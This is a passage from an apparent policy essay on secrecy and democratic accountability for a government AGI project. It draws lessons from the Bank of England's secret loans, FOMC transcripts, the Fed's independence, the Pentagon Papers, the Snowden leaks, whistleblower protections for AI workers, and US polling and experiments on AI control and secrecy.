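Plenderleith concluded that the secrecy had been right and that the Bank had reasonably waited for calmer markets. Nobody he interviewed disagreed, but many had taken part in the decisions. The people most likely to disagree were shareholders of Lloyds TSB, who voted to buy HBOS without knowing about the Bank's loans to it and found out only after the merger was complete. Michael Fallon, a Conservative member of Parliament, complained in City A.M.'s *Bank gave secret 62bn loan to HBOS and RBS* that officials had hidden the loans from them.

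Parliament's Treasury Committee accepted the case for keeping the loans from the public. But it objected that Darling had assumed he could inform the chairs only in writing, when he could have told them in person, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010). The other committee said the government had flouted a constitutional safeguard.

While the loans were secret, Parliament was debating whether to permit more secrecy. The Bank of England's *Changes to the Bank’s weekly reporting regime* reports that the Banking Act 2009 ended the Bank's duty to publish weekly accounts, and that a minister told legislators that disclosing support is sometimes in no one's interest. The debate was second-order publicity, because elected members openly discussed what officials might hide. But they discussed covert lending as a possibility, without knowing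 that the Bank had just done it on a huge scale.

The rules are stricter now. Under HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025), a finance minister who orders the Bank to carry out a secret support operation must tell the two committee chairs immediately, in confidence. Parliament is told once the Treasury decides secrecy is no longer needed. After 2009 ministers also agreed to reconsider secrecy every three months when the Treasury has guaranteed the loans. This system lets officials avoid an announcement during a crisis, but unlike the American one, it sets no deadline for disclosure.

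### Transcripts after five years

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has also had to adjust to its discussions being published after a delay. Its staff had kept transcripts of its meetings for years without most members knowing. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish them five years after each meeting.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after the change. Knowing that others would read their words might have made members prepare better or made them afraid to disagree. The economists expected the strongest effects among newer members, who still had reputations to build. They found evidence of both effects, and their measure of how much members influenced one another's discussion suggests that better preparation mattered more.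 Their earlier summary, *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed, though sterile* (2015), described the debate as better informed but more sterile.

Votes show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less certain. Between 1994 and 2013 the Fed's governors cast only four of the committee's 76 dissenting votes, and the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks cast the rest, according to a Cato Institute article, *How natural language processing will improve central bank*. The governors had dissented far more often in earlier decades. Publishing the transcripts may not explain the drop, because the Fed already published votes, and Alan Greenspan was an unusually dominant chairman for much of the period.

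A board overseeing AGI training would probably also prepare better if it knew that historians would read its debates. But if that made members hold back unpopular doubts, the harm could be greater than at a central bank. A doubt about interest rates can usually wait until the next meeting, while a doubt about a dangerous training run may come too late by then.

### How durable is the Fed's independence?

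Members of the Fed's board serve 14-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to remove one until August 2025, when Trump sought to fire Lisa Cook, accusing her of mortgage fraud. She denied it and said that he wanted to punish her for her votes on interest rates.

The Supreme Court decided Cook's case on June 29, 2026, together with a broader one about Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had fired from the Federal Trade Commission. In Slaughter's case, the court voted 6–3 to overturn a 1935 precedent and let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that protecting them from removal violates the separation of powers, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

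The court made an exception for the Fed because of its "unique historical status and role", which Roberts compared with that of the national banks of the early 1800s. It voted 5–4 to let Cook stay while her lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether the accusations were true or fully define "for cause". Trump promised further action. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told AP that the Fed's independence had survived but was weaker, because no other agency in Washington still shared it.

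The Fed's independence, the best established in American government, survived by one vote, and a new AGI agency would have no comparable history. Congress could pass a law giving job protection to members of the civilian safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, but under the Slaughter ruling a president could probably fire them anyway. Supporters of the ruling would say that this is democratic, since voters elect the president. That is a fair argument about who should set policy, but it is less persuasive about the decision to stop a training run, because a president who can dismiss the board at any time can't credibly promise to obey it.

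### An AGI project under Tucker's conditions

**Settled purpose.** Americans haven't agreed on what an AGI project would be for, or whether anyone should build AGI. Aschenbrenner wants to beat China, Chessen and Martell want a technology that the whole economy can use, and Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence. Americans agree more on narrower goals. Hardly anyone wants a foreign state to steal the weights or a model to escape its overseers, so a body whose only job was to prevent those things might qualify.

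An AGI project, like a central bank, would involve promises that politicians would struggle to keep. Its leaders might sincerely promise to stop training after a bad safety test, then find reasons to continue when a rival seemed close. As with interest rates, the benefit of breaking the promise comes immediately and the harm may come later. Officials whose careers don't depend on winning the race could keep the promise more easily. This is the strongest argument for insulating at least part of the project from politics.

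The project falls furthest short of the condition that an independent body shouldn't make large choices about values or about who gains and loses. The project's managers would help decide which agencies, companies and allies could use the most powerful technology in the country. They would also decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept, a question that technical knowledge can't settle, as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons. Interest rates also help some people at others' expense, but legislators can partly offset this through taxes and benefits. Legislators would find it much harder to take power back from whoever controlled AGI.

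Outsiders can check whether the Fed meets its 2 percent inflation target, because the government publishes inflation figures every month and the officials who calculate them don't work for the Fed. An AGI project has no equivalent target. Judging whether the US is "staying ahead of China" depends on secret estimates of Chinese progress, and the project's own staff might design and grade its safety tests. Congress could set simpler goals, such as reporting every serious incident within a week, but a project could meet them and still be dangerous.

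The Fed explains its interest rate decisions soon after making them, and outsiders can check much of the economic evidence. An AGI project could publish its rules and votes, but it would have to hide much of the evidence behind them. In this respect it would be closer to bank supervision, which Tucker distrusts.

Tucker argues that work that can't meet the conditions should stay under political control. For AGI, elected politicians would have to choose the purpose, the permitted uses and the acceptable risk, and an insulated board could at most enforce the limits they set.

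Congress could still adopt some of the practices that make central banks accountable. It could state the project's mandate in a public law, as it has for the Fed, and require the director to testify regularly. Testimony would help only if legislators knew enough to ask the right questions. The Bank of England's governor appeared before the Treasury Committee several times while the loans were secret, and the committee's members didn't know to ask about them. An auditor with full access would make the hearings more useful.

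Fixed delays are probably the most useful of these devices, but Congress would have to adapt them. They suit the Fed because news of a loan does much less damage once the borrower has recovered. News of a failed safety test may also do less damage once engineers have fixed the fault. Stolen weights could stay dangerous for much longer, so a deadline for publishing decisions and incidents should not apply to the weights. The Fed's two-year delay would also be too long if the project might reach AGI sooner. A delay of a few months, with committee leaders informed within a week, would be closer to the purpose of the Fed's rules. Officials who wanted more time should have to persuade someone outside the project.

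### The four questions

Americans knew that the Fed was lending and roughly how much, so the borrowers' names were a shallow secret. The British loans were a deep secret, kept even from the two committee chairs who should have heard about them. People did have some warning that such loans were possible, since central banks have lent to struggling banks for well over a century.

No one outside the executive branch or the Fed could block the American loans when officials made them. Congress changed the rules afterward. In Britain, Darling was an elected member of Parliament and answerable to it, but other members could not object to loans they didn't know about.

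Disclosure came after the banks had repaid the British loans, so it was too late to cancel them. Voters learned about the loans six months before a general election and could still use the information, but Lloyds shareholders could not. Congress and Parliament could both change the rules for the next crisis.

Congress had set the purpose beforehand. Since 1932, American law had let the Fed lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Few of the members who voted for that law could have expected programs worth more than $1 trillion, and Congress narrowed the lending power in 2010.

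## The Pentagon Papers and the Snowden disclosures

Bloomberg News got the Fed's loan records by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Courts rarely force the government to release classified files, so Americans have often learned about secret policies from leaks. Two of the most famous were the 1971 leak about decisions in the Vietnam War and the 2013 leak about the surveillance of telephone calls.

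### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam since 1945. The finished history was about 7,000 pages long. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on it, came to think the war was wrong and began photocopying the history in 1969. He took it to Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and later to other senators, but they didn't publish it. Neil Sheehan of *The New York Times* then obtained most of it from Ellsberg, and the *Times* began printing excerpts on June 13, 1971. Ellsberg kept the volumes on peace negotiations from the press to avoid disrupting diplomacy.

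The Pentagon Papers showed that several presidents had misled the public about the Vietnam War. Lyndon Johnson campaigned in 1964 saying he wanted no wider war, while his officials planned to bomb North Vietnam. They had drafted a congressional resolution authorizing force months before the Gulf of Tonkin clash that August. The United States was also directing secret South Vietnamese raids on the North's coast, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concealed from senators before they voted for the resolution.

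President Nixon's administration persuaded lower courts to halt publication. On June 30, 1971, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban on publishing. The ruling protected the newspapers from censorship before publication but gave Ellsberg no right to leak, and some justices suggested that prosecutors could still bring charges afterward. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. A judge dismissed the case in 1973 after learning that agents working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, so no jury decided whether the leak was a crime.

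The leak had little direct effect on the war. Congress had already repealed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution in January 1971, and Nixon was withdrawing troops, though American forces fought until 1973. The history stopped in 1968, so it revealed nothing about Nixon's conduct, such as the secret bombing of Cambodia. The leak did more damage to him indirectly. Some of the men behind the burglary of Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office went on to organize the Watergate break-in, and the resulting scandal ended his presidency.

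### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret files. One of the first articles, in *The Guardian*, included an order directing Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day, as ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority* recounts. The NSA received the numbers, times and lengths of the calls, but not the conversations. The order came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and then heard almost only from the government. Its judges had accepted that everyone's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations under section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, because investigators might want to search them later.

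Senator Ron Wyden already knew about the program from his seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from telling voters. He could have revealed the program in the Senate without risking prosecution, because the Constitution protects what legislators say there. Senator Mike Gravel had relied on that protection in 1971 to read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee hearing. But the Senate can discipline its members, and Wyden would probably have lost his access to classified information.

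The leak also let people challenge the program in court. Earlier in 2013, the Supreme Court had rejected a lawsuit against a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their own messages. The leaked order gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, the evidence it needed. On May 7, 2015, the Second Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court in New York, held that section 215 did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records. According to The Intercept (2015), Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The court did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and it declined to stop the program immediately because section 215 was due to expire on June 1.

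Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the day after that deadline. The act ended bulk collection after a 180-day transition period and required the government to ask phone companies for records connected to a specific search term. It also required the government to publish the surveillance court's important opinions, at least in summary. Bulk collection continued until November 29, 2015, and Lawfare reports that the Second Circuit refused to stop it sooner because Congress had now authorized it.

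Americans are still arguing about another program that Snowden exposed, which collects the communications of foreigners abroad under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That section lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress repeatedly failed to agree on renewing it (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The agencies expected to continue the surveillance until March 2027 under existing approvals.

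### The damage claimed

In 1971 the Nixon administration told the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers would gravely harm national security. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of such a threat.

The claims that Snowden caused damage are harder to dismiss, because he exposed methods the NSA was still using, while Ellsberg exposed a history that was about three years old. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that Snowden had caused "tremendous damage" and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Clapper said the disclosures had sped up the spread of strong encryption by about seven years. That is plausible, since technology companies encrypted more of their customers' messages after 2013, but encryption also protects those customers from criminals. The government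 published little evidence about lost intelligence sources or harm to particular people, perhaps for good reasons, so outsiders can't tell how large the damage was.

Officials had also exaggerated the benefits of the surveillance. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, claimed that the agency's programs had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. He later conceded that the phone records had been decisive in only one or two. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported finding no case in which the phone program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

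### Sagar on why democracies depend on leaks

Rahul Sagar explains in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* why the other safeguards keep failing. Transparency laws let officials withhold whatever would harm national security, and the same officials assess the harm. Judges can review the assessment but usually defer to it, because they think only the executive has all the relevant information. Legislators also depend on the executive for information. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping from the press, and Wyden joked about how little he had learned from serving on the committee.

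Sagar doesn't think better access would solve the problem. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that at least one legislator would always be honest enough to warn voters of a conspiracy. But a secret committee can't let each member decide what to publish, so it needs a rule such as a majority vote. A majority from the president's party may protect the president, while a majority from the other party may release secrets to embarrass him, and citizens can't tell which is happening. Investigating afterward doesn't fully solve this either, because officials control when documents become public, and a later administration may have its own reasons to hide them.

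Leaks don't depend on the executive's good faith. Sagar thinks democracies already rely on them, but that this doesn't make them legitimate. Voters never chose the leakers or the reporters, who may be partisan. When a source is anonymous, readers can't check the source's motives or see what the source left out. He cites Judith Miller of *The New York Times*, whose anonymous sources helped build the false case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Other journalists later exposed her mistakes, so Sagar thinks a competitive press can provide some control. But a leaker still makes a decision for the whole country that the public has assigned to someone else.

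Some people defend leaking as civil disobedience, in which someone openly breaks a law for moral reasons and accepts the punishment. Sagar objects that leakers also put other people's security at risk, often anonymously. The point about anonymity applies less to Ellsberg and Snowden, who both admitted what they had done. Ellsberg surrendered and stood trial, whereas Snowden left for Hong Kong before the first articles appeared and has lived in Russia since 2013. Ellsberg defended Snowden's decision to leave, saying that he himself had been free on bail to speak about the war, while Snowden would probably have been jailed until trial.

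Neither Ellsberg nor Snowden could count on being allowed to tell a jury why he leaked. Prosecutors charge leakers mainly under the Espionage Act of 1917, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. At Ellsberg's trial, the judge did not let him tell the jury why he had copied the papers.

### Why governments tolerate many leaks

Officials leak far more often than prosecutors charge anyone. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) argues that this is partly because leakers are hard to catch and partly because leniency helps senior officials, who use the press to test ideas, win arguments inside the government and promote their policies. They sometimes plant secret information, and reporters would distrust those stories if the government punished every real leak. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) notes that this could explain why officials have shown little enthusiasm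 for tougher laws against leaks. Pozen also thinks leaks make the public more willing to accept a powerful and secretive executive, because people expect to hear about its worst abuses.

Sagar (2013) replies that presidents have mostly failed to stop leaks, rather than chosen to allow them. He cites legal and technological obstacles and strong public feelings that make elected leaders cautious about prosecuting. Some later evidence supports him. The American Constitution Society (2017) cites the claim that the Obama administration prosecuted more leakers than all its predecessors combined, and that the first Trump administration promised to pursue leaks aggressively. This suggests officials wanted more control as digital records made sources easier to trace. But Obama's Justice Department charged only about ten people in eight years, which fits Pozen's view that the government still ignored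 most leaks.

Even if Pozen is right, officials would probably tolerate leaks about an AGI project's budget or internal disputes more than leaks about its technology. A project whose AI systems did most of the research would also have fewer employees who could leak.

### Conditions for a justified leak

Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) sets conditions under which a leak might be excusable. The leak should reveal an abuse of public authority and rest on clear and convincing evidence. The harm to security should not be out of proportion to the wrong. The leaker should disclose no more than necessary and be willing to be identified so that others can examine the leaker's motives.

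The leak of the Verizon order meets these conditions fairly well. The order was authentic, it concerned a program that an appeals court later found unlawful, and Snowden soon named himself. His other disclosures are harder to defend. Many concerned spying on foreign governments, which most Americans expect the NSA to do, and he left journalists to choose what to print. Ellsberg's leak was more selective, and he had gone to legislators first. But the Pentagon Papers mostly revealed deception, and a strict reader might not count deceiving voters as an abuse of authority. It should count when the question is consent, because voters deceived about a war haven't agreed to it.

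### The lawful alternatives

Sagar considers requiring people to report wrongdoing only to authorized overseers. Federal law does roughly this for classified information. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an intelligence employee or contractor may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general (an internal watchdog), who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint is not forwarded may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for doing so securely.

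The procedure can work. In 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed, and the House later impeached Trump.

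The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 didn't protect people from retaliation. Obama banned reprisals against intelligence employees in 2012. Congress put protections for employees into law in 2014 but didn't extend them to intelligence contractors until 2018, five years after Snowden's leak. Agencies largely judge these cases themselves, and courts rarely review the loss of a security clearance, which intelligence jobs require. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, used internal channels to report waste and illegal surveillance before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped the serious charges in exchange for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor.

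Fear of reprisal also affects what overseers hear. When Senate investigators said they couldn't find any analysts who had felt pressured over Iraq's weapons, a former intelligence official replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

Snowden faced a deeper problem, which stronger protection would not have solved. The House intelligence committee said he should have used the official channels. But the surveillance court had approved the phone program, and the committees that would have received his complaint already knew about it. A whistleblower can use lawful channels to tell overseers what officials have hidden from them, but those channels don't help much when the overseers approved the policy and only the public doesn't know about it.

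An engineer on an AGI project might also find that the 1998 act didn't cover the complaint. The act covers urgent concerns, which must involve an intelligence activity and can't be differences of opinion about public policy. A project run by the Department of Energy might not count as an intelligence activity, and officials could easily treat the warning "we are training this system too fast" as a difference of opinion about policy.

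### Protections for AI workers in late 2026

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, while many AI risks come from conduct that is still legal. Some companies had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticize them. Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had refused to sign such an agreement and expected to lose his OpenAI shares. The letter asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to warn the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public if those channels failed.

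In September 2025, California acted on part of this with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, which applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Any employee can report violations of the law itself, such as false statements about a model's risks. The largest developers must set up an anonymous internal channel and give their boards quarterly updates on the reports.

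The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes the California law but finds large gaps. The law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue. The law protects employees who warn the authorities, but not those who tell the press. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that it's unclear whether members of Congress count as federal authorities who may receive reports.

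The federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is broader and would cover contractors and former employees. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with senators from both parties. Workers could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", and could take the report to any member of Congress. Someone who won a retaliation case would get the job back with double back pay, and companies couldn't use contracts to remove these rights. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces "Urgently Needed" AI Whistleblower Bill*, AI workers lack the industry-specific protections that workers in nuclear and airline safety already have.

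The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. It was still pending on November 5 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A separate House proposal could weaken state protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would replace California's frontier safety law, among others, with federal rules.

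Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would give much protection to people on a classified project. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an engineer worried about a dangerous but legal government program would probably have no claim under it. A state law also cannot authorize anyone to give federal secrets to a state official who lacks clearance.

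The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts and doesn't mention classified information. An engineer who gave a secret test result to an uncleared regulator would be breaking the law, so the bill wouldn't protect them. Taking the result to a member of Congress might be lawful, but that would depend on who decides whether the member needs to know, which has long been disputed. The bill would also probably cover employees of a company working for the government but not employees of a federal agency, so people doing the same research could have different rights.

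Congress could fix some of this by requiring inspectors general to pass on warnings of serious danger to the public, even when nobody has broken the law. That would help an engineer reach a cleared legislator, but voters would not learn of the danger unless Congress also required a public summary.

### The four questions

Outsiders knew that the United States was fighting in Vietnam, but most didn't know about the covert raids or the plans for a wider war. The phone program was nearly a deep secret, although *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting call records. The government never confirmed the story, and nothing in the text of section 215 suggested that it covered everyone's calls.

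Congress could have refused to support the war, but it voted for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution on a false account of events. The surveillance court's judges heard no opposing lawyer before approving the phone program, which they had the power to reject. Congress could also have ended the program, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't share the administration's classified briefing paper with other representatives before they voted to extend section 215.

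The Pentagon Papers appeared about seven years after the decisions that mattered most, by which time more than 50,000 Americans had died. Voters could still press for an end to the war but could not undo the escalation. Snowden's disclosure also came about seven years after the surveillance court first approved the collection of phone records, but Congress was still able to end the collection.

Congress gave Johnson very broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia without knowing what he planned to do with it. It later authorized the government to collect records relevant to terrorism investigations, but the Second Circuit found that this did not extend to everyone's phone records.

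## What polls and experiments say about control and secrecy

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI since the start of 2025, and large majorities want the government to set rules for it. Pollsters have asked much less about whether the government should run the most powerful systems itself, and none seems to have asked whether it may do so in secret. Officials running a hidden AGI project might nonetheless claim that they can learn what the public wants from polls, without a public debate like the one Americans had after Snowden's leak revealed a program that officials had hidden from them.

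### Who should run the most powerful systems

Perhaps the closest question comes from RAND. In March and April 2025, it asked 2,000 adults on its own survey panel who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above".

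The most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat it as having no opinion, but someone who distrusted every institution on the list would have given the same answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. That majority gives little guidance on an AGI project because "public-private partnership" covers very different arrangements. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would count as one, and Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style program might too.

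People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while those who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. A president who wanted support for a national project would therefore have a reason to talk about China.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the full report on a survey of 2,000 adults taken between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. When respondents were asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI", international scientific organizations came first and national regulators a close second. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among people who knew least about what AI can already do.

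People support government rules for AI more than they support the government building it. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 survey by a nonprofit that wants independent experts to have more say over AI. Respondents preferred public AI infrastructure to private companies by 50 to 37 percent, but only 36 percent called it "very important" for the government to build that infrastructure. In an undated poll by the consultancy Public First, more people thought increasing government funding for AI research was a bad idea than a good one.

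Respondents give the government a larger role in polls about regulation, but how large depends on the choices pollsters offer. The polls below come from Fox News (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026), The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*AJC poll*, 2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania (2026), and the polling company Verasight (2026).

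| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | US voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Whether federal or state governments should lead on regulation | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
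| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Whether government or tech companies should have the final say on safety standards | Government 49% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Whether the government should regulate more, rather than companies regulating themselves | Government, nearly 70% |

Congress got 24 percent when the other options were the tech industry, the states and the president, while the federal government got 52 percent when the only other option was the states. The president's 11 percent is the most relevant result for an AGI project, because a president might be able to start one without a new law. But the poll was about oversight, and voters might answer differently about a weapons program.

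### Trust in government and companies

Early in 2026, Fox News found that 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023. But by February, with a Republican in the White House, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Trust in the government is thus partly trust in whoever is running it. Voters who accepted an AGI project under a president they liked might not accept it under the next one, who would inherit the system.

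The public doesn't clearly trust companies more than government. In a September 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet Fathom found that 61 percent trusted tech companies on AI, against 51 percent for federal agencies and 37 percent for elected officials. People may trust companies more than their executives, or the results may differ because the pollsters asked different questions. Independent experts were the most trusted group in Fathom's survey, at 71 percent. This gives some support to an insulated safety board, but experts cleared to work inside a secret project might not seem independent to the public.

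An older survey is more encouraging for a government project. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans trusted university researchers and the US military most to develop AI. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Most thought that tech companies should be allowed to limit how others use their AI (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026), but a company absorbed into a government project would probably lose that power.

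### Whether to slow down

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 30 percent of adults chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in mid-September wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Many people evidently want the country both to slow down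 and to stay ahead, and officials could cite these polls in support of either goal.

The public is more cautious about AI that would surpass humans. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a cautious approach to AI, found in June 2026 that 82 percent of respondents agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That figure is probably too high because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The surveys were about AI in general or about companies, so they don't show whether people would make an exception for their own government.

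### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute's polls show most clearly how much support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. The institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed that such systems were safe. In its survey of 1,007 likely voters, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. The institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) shows a similar pattern in January 2025, when 48 percent chose the ban over no regulation and 20 percent chose it over safety mandates.

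Margins are also narrower when a question mentions China or American control. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked 2,000 adults in 2025 to choose between faster AI progress and "more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress". They chose oversight by 54 to 23 percent. In March 2026, RMG Research (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether limited regulation was a bigger risk than "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". They chose limited regulation as the bigger risk by only 43 to 33. Fathom found that 83 percent wanted to slow down AGI until people understood the risks better, but that people preferred international coordination on AGI to full American control by only 49 to 41.

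An official who wanted to show public support for a secret project could probably get a majority to say yes by asking whether the government should protect AGI from Chinese spies. An opponent could probably get a majority to say no by asking whether the government should build, without telling voters, a system that might escape human control.

People also answer questions about things they have barely considered. In a study from around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. AGI is more familiar, but Public First found that 44 percent of Americans didn't know that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence.

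### Experiments on secrecy

The poll question closest to the issue of secrecy comes from Verasight's June 2026 survey, in which 89 percent supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of all their internal safety testing. Safety test results are the information voters would most need about an AGI project. But the question was about companies, and Verasight's summary does not mention any harm to security from publishing.

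Psychologists and political scientists have studied secrecy more directly by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, reports three experiments on whether people think information is better because it is secret. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending a foreign policy. In another, people read government papers about selling fighter jets to Taiwan and rated the information as higher quality when the researchers described the papers as secret. People also judged others' decisions more favorably when they believed those decisions were based on secret information.

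This habit is not always foolish. Governments do collect some valuable information secretly, so someone who has to judge a document quickly might treat a "Top Secret" stamp as a sign of quality. But the stamp is a poor guide if officials overclassify as often as insiders have estimated. The experiments also suggest that a president who said classified intelligence showed China was close to AGI might persuade people partly because they couldn't see the intelligence. The more their support depended on that secrecy, the weaker it would be as a form of consent.

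*Why So Secretive?* (2020), by political scientist Rachel Myrick, used survey experiments that varied whether the US government had acted secretly abroad and whether it had succeeded. Americans may object to secrecy in principle, but success affected their approval more than secrecy did. The high approval of the atomic bombings in August 1945 fits this pattern. If the pattern holds for AI, officials who built AGI in secret would have little reason to fear public disapproval of the secrecy if the project went well.

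The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has tested whether openness makes people more willing to accept decisions. In a 2011 experiment on setting health care priorities, she found that showing people more of the process could make it seem less legitimate. In a later experiment, openness was less likely to help when officials had to weigh human lives against money than when they were deciding on subjects such as culture or leisure. Choosing how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster AI is also a life-and-death choice, so publishing the board's reasoning might well make an AGI project less popular.

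Her 2014 study with Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam is more useful for designing a project. They gave people short descriptions of decisions in schools and found that openness could increase acceptance. But officials who decided behind closed doors and carefully explained the decision afterward did about as well as those who let people watch. An open process did better only when the participants came close to the ideal of a fair, reasoned debate. Officials could therefore keep an AGI board's discussions private and publish its decisions and reasons without losing much public acceptance. But they could also win acceptance with a well-written explanation that nobody outside could check.

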